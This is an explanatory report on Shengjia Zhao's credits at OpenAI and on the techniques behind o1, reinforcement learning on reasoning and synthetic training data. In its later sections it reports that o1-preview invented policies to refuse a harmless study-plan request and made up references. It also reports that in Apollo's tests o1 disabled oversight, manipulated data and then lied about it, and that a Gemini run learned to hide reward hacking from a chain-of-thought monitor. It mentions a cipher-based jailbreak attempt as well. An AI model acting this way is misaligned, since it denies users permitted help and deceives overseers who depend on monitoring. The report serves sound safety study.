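# Shengjia Zhao's work on OpenAI's reasoning models and synthetic data

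## Zhao's work at OpenAI before o1, 2022 to 2024

Shengjia Zhao is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until June 2025. During that time the company released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1, its first "reasoning model". Zhao then joined Meta and in July 2025 became chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta had founded weeks earlier to build its most advanced models.

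Meta based its case for Zhao on his work from these years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced the new division to staff in a memo that Fortune published in full. The memo describes Zhao as "co-creator of ChatGPT, GPT-4, all mini models, 4.1 and o3" and as the former lead of synthetic data (training data that a model writes) at OpenAI, and it gives no other qualification. OpenAI's own documents cover most of the same models, but they list narrower roles for Zhao, and in a few places much more specific ones.

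### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

A large language model such as GPT-4 first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. During this stage, called pretraining, which is the largest part of training, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives the correct next token a higher probability. They measure its error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.3 if the probability was one tenth.

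The result is a "base model", which OpenAI says can solve problems but is not user-friendly and may produce inappropriate content. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI, people write sample answers and rate the model's own answers, and the company trains the model further on both. OpenAI spent six months on this for GPT-4 before releasing the model.

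Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries an answer, receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Somebody or something has to supply the score, and people are too slow to read millions of answers. The standard solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then does the scoring in their place. In the usual design the reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and training fits these numbers so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

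$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point gap means people would pick A about 73% of the time. In RLHF, the language model learns only from these scores, so the assistant picks up the reward model's flaws.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked how many pens there are in three boxes of twelve plus five loose ones first writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 + 5 = 41, then answers. In GPT-4's time, this was mainly a prompting technique. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of grade-school math problems when OpenAI prompted it with five worked examples and chain of thought. Training a model by RL to reason at length came later, with o1.

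### What "pretraining scale" meant

According to Fast Company Middle East, AI laboratories made almost all of their gains between 2020 and 2023 by pretraining with more data and computing power, a strategy known in shorthand as "pretraining scale". Its theoretical support came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported the empirical finding that loss falls as a power of $C$, the compute spent on pretraining, as $C$ grows.

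OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) writes the law as

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $b$ is negative and $c$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Take an exponent of −0.05 for illustration and ignore the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, which is 0.891, so the loss falls by about 11%. A second factor of ten takes off another 11% of what is left. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million times. The floor makes the bargain worse: if the loss is 2 and the floor is 1, only the upper half shrinks, and the tenfold increase brings the loss down to 1.89, a drop of about 5%.

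Those are poor returns, but companies paid for them because they could predict them. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the GPT-4 team accurately predicted its final loss by fitting the curve to smaller runs, none of which used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This worked well for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. Researchers can't tell from a lower loss which abilities a model will gain, and the GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledges that some remain hard to predict.

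### From Stanford to GPT-4's reward model

Before joining OpenAI, Zhao worked in academic machine learning. VentureBeat mentions widely cited papers at the field's main conferences on generative models and fair representations. Generative models, which include language models, learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Fair representations encode data about people in ways that keep what a prediction needs while hiding attributes such as sex or race. Jim Fan, a director of robotics at Nvidia who knew Zhao at Stanford, warmly praised the appointment at Meta, but a friend's praise is little evidence of what Zhao did at OpenAI.

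The memo lists ChatGPT first, and press reports make their strongest claims about Zhao's role in that product. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* credits Zhao, without naming a source, with helping to build ChatGPT's first training pipeline and core training methods for GPT-4. In Bloomberg's *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, Wagner (2025) called Zhao a co-author of the "original ChatGPT research paper".

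The phrase "co-author of the paper" misdescribes how ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022 with a web post labelled "Product", which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *ChatGPT's November 2022 launch*. For the method, the post refers readers to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows written instructions, and mentions slight differences in data collection. Wagner may have meant the launch post. If Wagner meant the research behind ChatGPT, that would be InstructGPT, and Zhao is not in the GPT-4 report's separate list of people for "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work". The phrase is therefore not evidence of Zhao's part in ChatGPT, though none of this makes that part doubtful.

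Zhao's work on GPT-4 is the best documented from this period. The GPT-4 report's credits name 23 core contributors to "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", most with a short job title, and Zhao's is "Reward model lead". John Schulman was overall lead of the group and Barret Zoph was overall training lead. The credits also list Zhao as one of 12 people under "Flagship training runs", one of nine who evaluated ChatGPT, and one of ten who built the infrastructure that lets models grade other models. A colleague in the reinforcement learning group, Rapha Gontijo-Lopes, has the label "Synthetic data". The long pretraining section does not list Zhao.

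Zhao led work on the component of RLHF that turns human preferences into a training signal, and the GPT-4 report contains some evidence of how RLHF affected the model. The base model and the RLHF model performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI attributes GPT-4's ability on exams mainly to pretraining. RLHF greatly improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses a true statement over a popular falsehood. The base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training made that match worse.

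The report also describes a weakness of learned reward models. When the instructions to human raters were too vague, the resulting assistant could give dangerous advice or refuse harmless requests. OpenAI therefore added "rule-based reward models", copies of GPT-4 that used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a safe reply. Each class earned its own reward. It is unclear whether this work fell under Zhao's title, because OpenAI gave no job description and deliberately withheld details of the training method. "Co-creator of GPT-4" is a defensible description of someone with a lead role in post-training, but it would be a mistake to read it as a claim about the pretraining that gave GPT-4 most of its measured ability.

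### The credits, model by model

After GPT-4, Zhao's clearest credits are for small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists Zhao among about 200 core contributors under "Language" for GPT-4o, the company's main 2024 model for text, images and sound. Zhao is not among the leads listed for pretraining, post-training, architecture and many other jobs. VentureBeat inferred a "key role" in both GPT-4 and GPT-4o because Zhao is listed as a co-author of their papers. Zhao's job title supports that inference for GPT-4, but being one of about 200 core contributors is weak evidence of a key role in GPT-4o.

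OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists Zhao as one of eight leads on the smaller version of GPT‑4o. The model's selling point was its price of 15 cents per million input tokens, more than 60% below that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It scored 82% on a broad test of academic knowledge. When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in January 2025, it listed Zhao among eight people under "Training". Hongyu Ren and Kevin Lu are also on both lists. Two lists are limited evidence, but they suggest that a small group continued this line of work from one release to the next.

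OpenAI released the larger o3 in April 2025, together with o4-mini. Its contributor list for o3 names more than 300 people alphabetically, without categories, and includes Zhao (OpenAI, 2025). The same month, OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, a family of three models for software developers, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. Zhao's credit for GPT-4.1 in the table comes from Meta.

| Model | Source of the credit | What it credits Zhao with |
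|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI paper: GPT-4 report, OpenAI | One of nine names under "ChatGPT evaluations" |
| ChatGPT | Meta's memo, in Fortune | "Co-creator" |
| ChatGPT | Press: Wagner | Co-author of the "original ChatGPT research paper" |
| ChatGPT | Press: The Decoder | Helped build the first training pipeline |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI paper: GPT-4 report, OpenAI | "Reward model lead"; also under flagship training runs and model-graded evaluation |
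| GPT-4 | Meta's memo, in Fortune | "Co-creator" |
| GPT-4 | Press: VentureBeat | "Co-creator", with a "key role" |
| GPT-4 | Press: The Decoder | Helped build core training methods |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI paper: system card, OpenAI | One of about 200 core contributors under "Language" |
| GPT-4o | Press: VentureBeat | A "key role" |
| GPT-4o mini | Credits on release page, OpenAI | One of eight leads |
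| o3-mini | Credits on release page, OpenAI | One of eight names under "Training" |
| o4-mini | Credits on release page, OpenAI | In an uncategorised list shared with o3 |
| "All mini models" | Meta's memo, in Fortune | "Co-creator" |
| GPT-4.1 | Meta's memo, in Fortune | "Co-creator" |
| o3 | Credits on release page, OpenAI | In an uncategorised list of more than 300 names |
| o3 | Meta's memo, in Fortune | "Co-creator" |

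Zuckerberg described all of Zhao's roles as "co-creator", but OpenAI's documents show that they were very unequal. The memo also omits o1, although OpenAI lists Zhao as one of its 21 "foundational contributors".

### What contributor lists can show

OpenAI's lists are good evidence of membership because the company published them while Zhao still worked there, before anyone had a reason to argue over Zhao's standing at Meta. Where a list has categories, they also roughly indicate the kind of work. "Reward model lead" is about the most informative label in these documents.

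OpenAI's contributor lists don't show who had an idea or how much each person did. Zhao is near the bottom of the GPT-4 lists because OpenAI sorted them alphabetically. The categories also change with every release. GPT-4's contributors are listed by job title, GPT-4o's as leads and core contributors, and o3-mini's by broad function, while o3's list has no categories. Zhao's move from "lead" to an undivided list of hundreds doesn't indicate a smaller role, because the later list has no category for leads.

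Even job titles can mislead. The GPT-4 report lists Zhao's colleague Jakub Pachocki as overall lead of pretraining and another colleague, Szymon Sidor, as "Optimization vice lead", one of two vice leads in that section. Those titles rank Sidor below Pachocki, but in *Jakub and Szymon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the two men led GPT-4's pretraining together and have not had enough public credit. Zhao's titles could overstate or understate his role by as much.

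## The o1 model and reinforcement learning on chains of thought, from September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI posted the same day, is the fullest public account of the model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a chain of thought by default. During training, the model became better at breaking hard steps into easier ones and at dropping an approach that wasn't working.

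### Accuracy against compute

OpenAI's main evidence for the method is a pair of graphs. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States, counting only the model's first attempt at each problem. One graph plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI spent on RL. The other plots it against test-time compute, which is the compute the model uses while it answers. The compute axes are logarithmic and the points climb steadily, so accuracy roughly follows

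$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is compute and $b$ is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase buys. If $b$ were 20, ten times the compute would take a model from 30% to 50%, and another factor of ten would take it to 70%. OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes, so outsiders can't work out the real $b$. The line also has to flatten at some point, because no model can score above 100%.

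As with the pretraining law, a company can use such curves to estimate how much performance will improve with more compute. It pays for RL once but for test-time compute with every answer. OpenAI said that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, but did not list them. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI reported that it had increased both RL compute and reasoning at answer time by another order of magnitude, and that performance had kept rising.

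The September 2024 post compares o1 with GPT-4o on three main tests. Two of them use Codeforces, a competitive programming site that gives its users Elo ratings, as in chess, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Test | How OpenAI scored it | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | One attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
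| AIME 2024 | Most common answer in 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces | Elo rating, up to 10 submissions per problem | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond | One attempt per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Most common answer in 64 attempts | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

The number of attempts matters a lot on the AIME. OpenAI also had o1 write 1,000 attempts at each problem and used a "learned scoring function" to pick the best, which raised the score to 93%. That is nearly 20 points above the single-attempt result, from the same model. The fair comparison with GPT-4o is one attempt against one attempt, and the gap is still enormous. (In the text of the post OpenAI puts GPT-4o at 12%, not 9.3%, which changes little.)

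o1's gains over GPT-4o varied by subject and task. With one attempt per question on GPQA, o1 scored 33 points higher in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some writing tasks.

Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, contrasts two kinds of problem in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, whereas checking an answer about the capital of Bhutan is as hard as producing it. Longer reasoning helps with the Sudoku because a solver can try many possibilities and recognise the right one. Easy checking also helps in training, because RL needs a score for every attempt.

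### How RL on reasoning works

OpenAI did not publish the RL algorithm, the source of the score for each attempt or the problems used for practice. In the o1 system card, a safety document from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) describes the pretraining data only as a mix of public, licensed and in-house datasets whose key components include "reasoning data". Zhao had led the reward model work on GPT-4, but no public document connects that work to the scoring function that ranked the AIME attempts, which sounds like a kind of reward model. The model that ranked finished answers may also differ from the one that scored attempts during training.

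*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its own reasoning model, is the best public guide to this kind of training, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's method is the same. In the paper's cleanest experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL to a base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The practice problems included mathematics with known answers and programming tasks with test cases, so a simple program could check the results. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in a marked block before the answer. It avoided learned reward models here because a model under heavy RL tends to find and exploit their flaws.

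For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. Say it writes 8 and 2 are right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. In simplified form, training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \log \pi(o_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $o_i$ on problem $q$, and $A_i$ is the attempt's weight. An attempt's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update pushes up the tokens in right attempts and pushes down those in wrong ones. DeepSeek also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.433 here and makes them +1.73 and −0.58, and it limits how far one update can move the model.

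Nobody grades the individual steps, so if a correct attempt contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. But over many thousands of problems, a habit such as checking a result appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so training strengthens it. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought became much longer. They were also hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added training on written examples, many of them generated by models.

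If all 8 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL with this kind of reward therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

### Does RL add ability?

That limitation is close to the main objection to the method, which is that RL only makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable. Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models, using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then

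$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A large $k$ therefore reveals abilities that the model rarely shows in a single attempt.

The RL-trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$ than its RL-trained version did. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each, one base model solved every problem that its RL-trained version solved, plus four more. Yue's group concluded that RL concentrates a model on solution routes it already had, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones.

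One reply is that base models reach some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand tries can reach the right one through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the AIME at every $k$ they tried. But luck can't explain all of the base models' correct answers, since Yue's group had read chains of thought for the hardest problems and found valid ones from the base models in most cases.

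Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 varied problems. The trained model solved some types of puzzle that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue used artificial problems to control exactly what pretraining covered. They found that RL added real ability when the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do, and otherwise mostly didn't. This makes sense of both sets of results, and is what one would expect given the zero weights.

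None of these experiments used o1, and OpenAI's runs were probably far larger. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), by then OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the advance in terms that partly fit the sceptics' view, as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". But he also reports that reasoning models are now starting to push the boundaries of science. On problems that long, the difference between a rare ability and a missing one matters little in practice. If a proof takes 50 decisions and a base model gets each one right half the time, it will find the whole proof about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If RL raises the success rate per decision to 95%, the model will find the proof about once in 13 attempts. Even if the sceptics are right about where the ability comes from, RL would still have made it usable.

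### Zhao's place on the o1 credits page

OpenAI divides its o1 credits into "Reasoning Research" and "Reasoning Technical Safety". The research part first lists the 21 foundational contributors, including Zhao. Below them are seven people under "Leadership", 47 core contributors and more than 90 contributors, followed by managers and executives. The names are again in alphabetical order.

This is a much stronger credit than being one of about 200 core contributors to GPT-4o, but it's unclear what work it recognises. OpenAI doesn't define "foundational" or give job titles for the 21 people in that category. They include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left the company in May 2024, four months before the release, which suggests the list may credit people who did the early research. He is only one of the 21, however, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to honour a co-founder.

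The page does not list Zhao under "Leadership", where Jerry Tworek is labelled "overall", or in any of the safety lists. Zhao's absence from the safety lists is informative because OpenAI allowed people to appear twice. Boaz Barak, for example, is listed as both a research contributor and a safety lead. The page is therefore evidence that Zhao had a central role in the research on o1, but not that Zhao ran the project or worked on its safety testing. It has no category for reward models or synthetic data, Zhao's two specialities according to other documents.

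Pachocki dates the first convincing results in o1's development to mid-2023, in a research project called "RLSlow", and recalls spending that night at the office with Szymon Sidor, trying to understand the results. Zhao was already at OpenAI by then. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown says that much of the earlier research didn't work and that OpenAI's leaders kept investing anyway. Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve models at mathematics, and became convinced when a model trained with the new method beat all of the team's specialised systems. Reading its chains of thought, Lightman saw it get stuck and write "Wait, this is wrong. Let me take a step back". The team called this backtracking, and Lightman had doubted that a model that only predicts the next token would ever do it.

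Neither Lightman nor Pachocki names Zhao in describing the breakthrough. That omission means little, since Pachocki names only Sidor and Lightman names no one. Brown, Lightman and Ilge Akkaya, the third researcher in the interview, are also foundational contributors, so the category includes people OpenAI was happy to have represent o1 publicly. The accounts of the breakthrough give a date and a rough sequence of events, but we can't tell from them which part was Zhao's.

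### Reading the model's reasoning

Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the value of o1's reasoning for safety while developing the models. Before o1, researchers who wanted to look inside a language model had to work with its activations, large blocks of numbers from which they could extract only simple concepts. A chain of thought is mostly ordinary language. A person or another model can read it and check for problems if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, which OpenAI called an open research question.

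OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model. It argued that monitoring the chain of thought works only if the model can write freely, so the company must not train it to follow policies or please users. A chain of thought without that training may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want to show people. In the 2024 post OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without ranking its reasons. Pachocki now says that the main priority was protecting the reasoning from pressure to clean it up, and that preventing distillation, in which a rival trains a model on o1's output, was secondary. He is an interested party speaking two years later, but the worry about that pressure has turned out to be well founded.

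*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

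If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, a monitor reading the reasoning would have missed about 11 hacks in every 100 at first, and 46 in every 126 later. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such wording. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

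In an early attempt at monitoring, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts. GPT-4o read both the reasoning and the answer, and flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In 91 cases, o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. For example, it decided that helping with a university study plan would be cheating. In 43 cases, it had made something up, usually a reference, and its reasoning contained evidence that it was doing so. OpenAI found no case of deception for any purpose other than satisfying the user's request.

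The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small test set. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have flagged about 8,000 of them, but it flagged only 0.17% of all responses, so it clearly raised few false alarms. Its errors may instead have been mostly missed deception, in which case the true rate of deception is higher than 0.17%.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and then let it find evidence that its developers wanted something else. According to OpenAI's system card, o1 tried to disable an apparent oversight mechanism in 5% of runs and covertly manipulated data in 19%. When Apollo questioned it afterwards, it denied what it had done or made up an explanation in 99% of cases. Without the instruction to pursue the goal strongly, data manipulation fell to 6%. Apollo had designed the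 scenarios to bring out such behaviour, and thought catastrophic results were unlikely because o1 was not yet capable enough as an agent. OpenAI did not give Apollo access to the chain of thought, which was also hidden from users, so the testers had to ask the model for short summaries of its reasoning.

In July 2025, researchers from several competing laboratories argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), called such reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Its co-authors included Mark Chen, one of the seven people listed under "Leadership" in the o1 credits. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that RL at the scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability.

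By September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's evaluations showed its ability to rely on this kind of monitoring "progressively diminishing". One cause he gives is that models now reason while talking to people and using tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at controlling its chain of thought when it was released, but nobody noticed because the benchmark to measure this didn't exist yet. Pachocki's last cause is better pretraining, which lets models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

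## Synthetic data at OpenAI and the claim that Zhao led it, 2024 to 2026

### The evidence for the role

The claim that Zhao led synthetic data at OpenAI rests on one line of Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025, which Fortune published: "Previously led synthetic data at OpenAI." Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs* reproduces the same memo, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither OpenAI nor Zhao appears to have publicly confirmed the claim. When Zhao became chief scientist in July, VentureBeat quoted a statement about building and aligning superintelligence at Meta that didn't mention synthetic data.

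Later profiles add little. NDTV gives Zhao's OpenAI title as "Member of Technical Staff", which is generic and doesn't indicate whether someone leads anything. It also credits Zhao with "several OpenAI mini models, including GPT-4.1 and o3". Neither of those is a mini model, so this looks like a garbled copy of the memo's list ("all mini models, 4.1 and o3"), in which case it doesn't corroborate the memo.

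The scope of "led synthetic data" is also unclear. Zuckerberg wrote that another recruit, Jiahui Yu, had led "the perception team", and that Hongyu Ren had led "a group for post-training". For Zhao he gave only a subject, with no team, dates or headcount. OpenAI's job advertisements from 2024 show at least two teams hiring for synthetic data work. *Research Scientist, Mid-training* was for a team that worked across pretraining and post-training and had contributed to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. *Research Scientist, Pre-training Synthetic Data* was for the Data Scaling team, which studied how to get the most out of both real and synthetic data. Zhao may have run one of these efforts, coordinated several, or led the synthetic data work for particular models.

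The claim is probably true in some form. Six of the other ten people in the memo had also worked on OpenAI's models and would have noticed a false claim, though Zuckerberg had a reason to flatter his recruits. The claim also fits Zhao's documented work on reward models and small models, since both often involve training on model-written text. But nobody outside OpenAI and Meta can tell how large his role was.

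### Three uses of model-written data

The simplest use is distillation. A strong "teacher" model answers a large set of prompts, engineers throw out the bad answers, and they train a smaller "student" model to predict the teacher's text token by token. A company that owns both models can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to "big" as the next word and 0.3 to "large". The text shows only the word the teacher picked, but the probabilities also tell the student that the other word was a good choice. Training then minimises

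$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The company pays for the teacher's answers once and then saves money on every answer the student gives. OpenAI tells developers that they can get similar results at lower cost and latency by training GPT-4o mini further on GPT-4o's outputs. In its release post for GPT-4o mini, OpenAI did not say whether it had made the model itself by distillation. Distillation is a reasonable guess, but even for this model, the link between Zhao's credit as a lead and synthetic data is an inference.

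Engineers can also use synthetic data to train a model without a stronger teacher. The model attempts each problem many times, a checker accepts some of the attempts, and engineers train the model on those. An influential early version for reasoning is *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", by Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues. They showed a model a few worked examples and had it write its reasoning and an answer for every problem in a dataset. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers. Where the model had failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that reached it. Then they trained the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved model. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about as good as a version of GPT-3 roughly 30 times its size that had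 trained on the answers alone.

How well this works depends heavily on the checker. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and makes 16 attempts. On average 3.2 are right and 12.8 are wrong. If the checker accepts every right solution and 5% of wrong ones, it keeps 3.2 right solutions and 0.64 wrong ones, so 17% of the kept data is wrong. In general, with a success rate $p$ and a false acceptance rate $f$,

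$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

On a harder problem, which the model solves only 2% of the time, the same checker keeps on average 0.32 right solutions and 0.78 wrong ones. That makes 71% of the kept data wrong, so the model would train mostly on its own wrong answers. More attempts don't help, because they increase the right and wrong solutions in the same proportion. To get the wrong share back down to 17%, the checker would have to be 12 times stricter, accepting only about 0.4% of wrong solutions. The method is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where new training data would be most useful.

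This is one reason mathematics and programming came first, since automatic checks there seldom accept a wrong result. Even there, the checks cover only the result. On a multiple-choice question with five options, worthless reasoning will reach the right answer about a fifth of the time, and *STaR* would have kept that reasoning.

The most ambitious use is to have a reasoning model write material for the next base model. Engineers pick subjects that the web covers poorly, have the reasoning model write explanations and worked solutions, filter them, and mix them into the pretraining data. They then train the new base model with RL, which gives them a better reasoning model to write the next batch.

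This is attractive because the two stages can help each other. RL needs problems that the model sometimes solves. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight. If better pretraining data raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 34%, making the problem usable for RL.

### OpenAI's practice

The first reports that OpenAI was using one model to generate training data for another came in August 2024, shortly before it released o1. The Information reported that OpenAI was using a model code-named Strawberry to develop Orion, its next flagship. A person with knowledge of the matter said the full-size Strawberry was generating training data for Orion. OpenAI was also working on a smaller, distilled version of Strawberry for ChatGPT. The Decoder relayed a comparison between Strawberry's method and *STaR*,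 and noted that Altman had said in May that the company was experimenting with synthetic data.

Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, identified o1 as the model code-named Strawberry. *GPT-5*, a timeline of OpenAI's releases, quotes Altman's February 2025 statement that OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 Orion internally.

OpenAI has partly confirmed the press reports. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes new alignment techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models", and credits them with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer and more natural in conversation. But OpenAI didn't name the smaller models, and the benefits it described differ from those in the press reports, where examples of complex reasoning were expected to reduce Orion's errors.

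Orion was not the great leap that OpenAI may have hoped o1's data would produce. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, and the finished model showed no clear improvement across the board. This is only weak evidence against training on synthetic data, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Orion's training data came from o1.

OpenAI was much more explicit about its use of synthetic data for GPT-5. At the launch in August 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics. According to the transcript on Coconote, he said the aim was to make "the right kind of data" rather than just more of it, and described the process as an early form of a loop in which each generation of models helps train the next. In an interview summarised by Forward Future,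 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also described model-written data as strategically important, especially for coding.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI uses a reasoning model's output to train a successor, but it is a claim made at a product launch. OpenAI gave no quantities and did not compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the curriculum. Zhao had left by then. The work may well have started while he was there, but Bubeck did not say who did it.

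OpenAI's most detailed account of a synthetic data pipeline is *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how Melody Guan and colleagues taught the o-series models the company's safety policies without any human-written answers. They started with a reasoning model that had no safety training. For each test request, they put the relevant policy text into the model's instructions, and the model wrote a chain of thought that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model, which was also given the policy, filtered the results. The team then deleted the policy text from the instructions and trained the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn the policy itself and recall it when needed. Finally, they trained the model with RL, using scores from the same reward model.

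In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, recognises the trick, goes through the policy and refuses. Across the tests in the paper, o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o did, and refused fewer harmless requests. This is a good result because improving one usually makes the other worse. The weak point is again the reward model that does the checking. It both selects the training examples and scores the model afterwards, so an error in how it interprets a policy can affect both steps.

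Deliberative alignment is also in tension with OpenAI's argument, three months earlier, against training the chain of thought to follow policies, because it trains directly on chains of thought that discuss policy. The researchers partly addressed this by hiding the chain of thought from the reward model during RL, which removes the pressure on it at that stage but not in the earlier stage.

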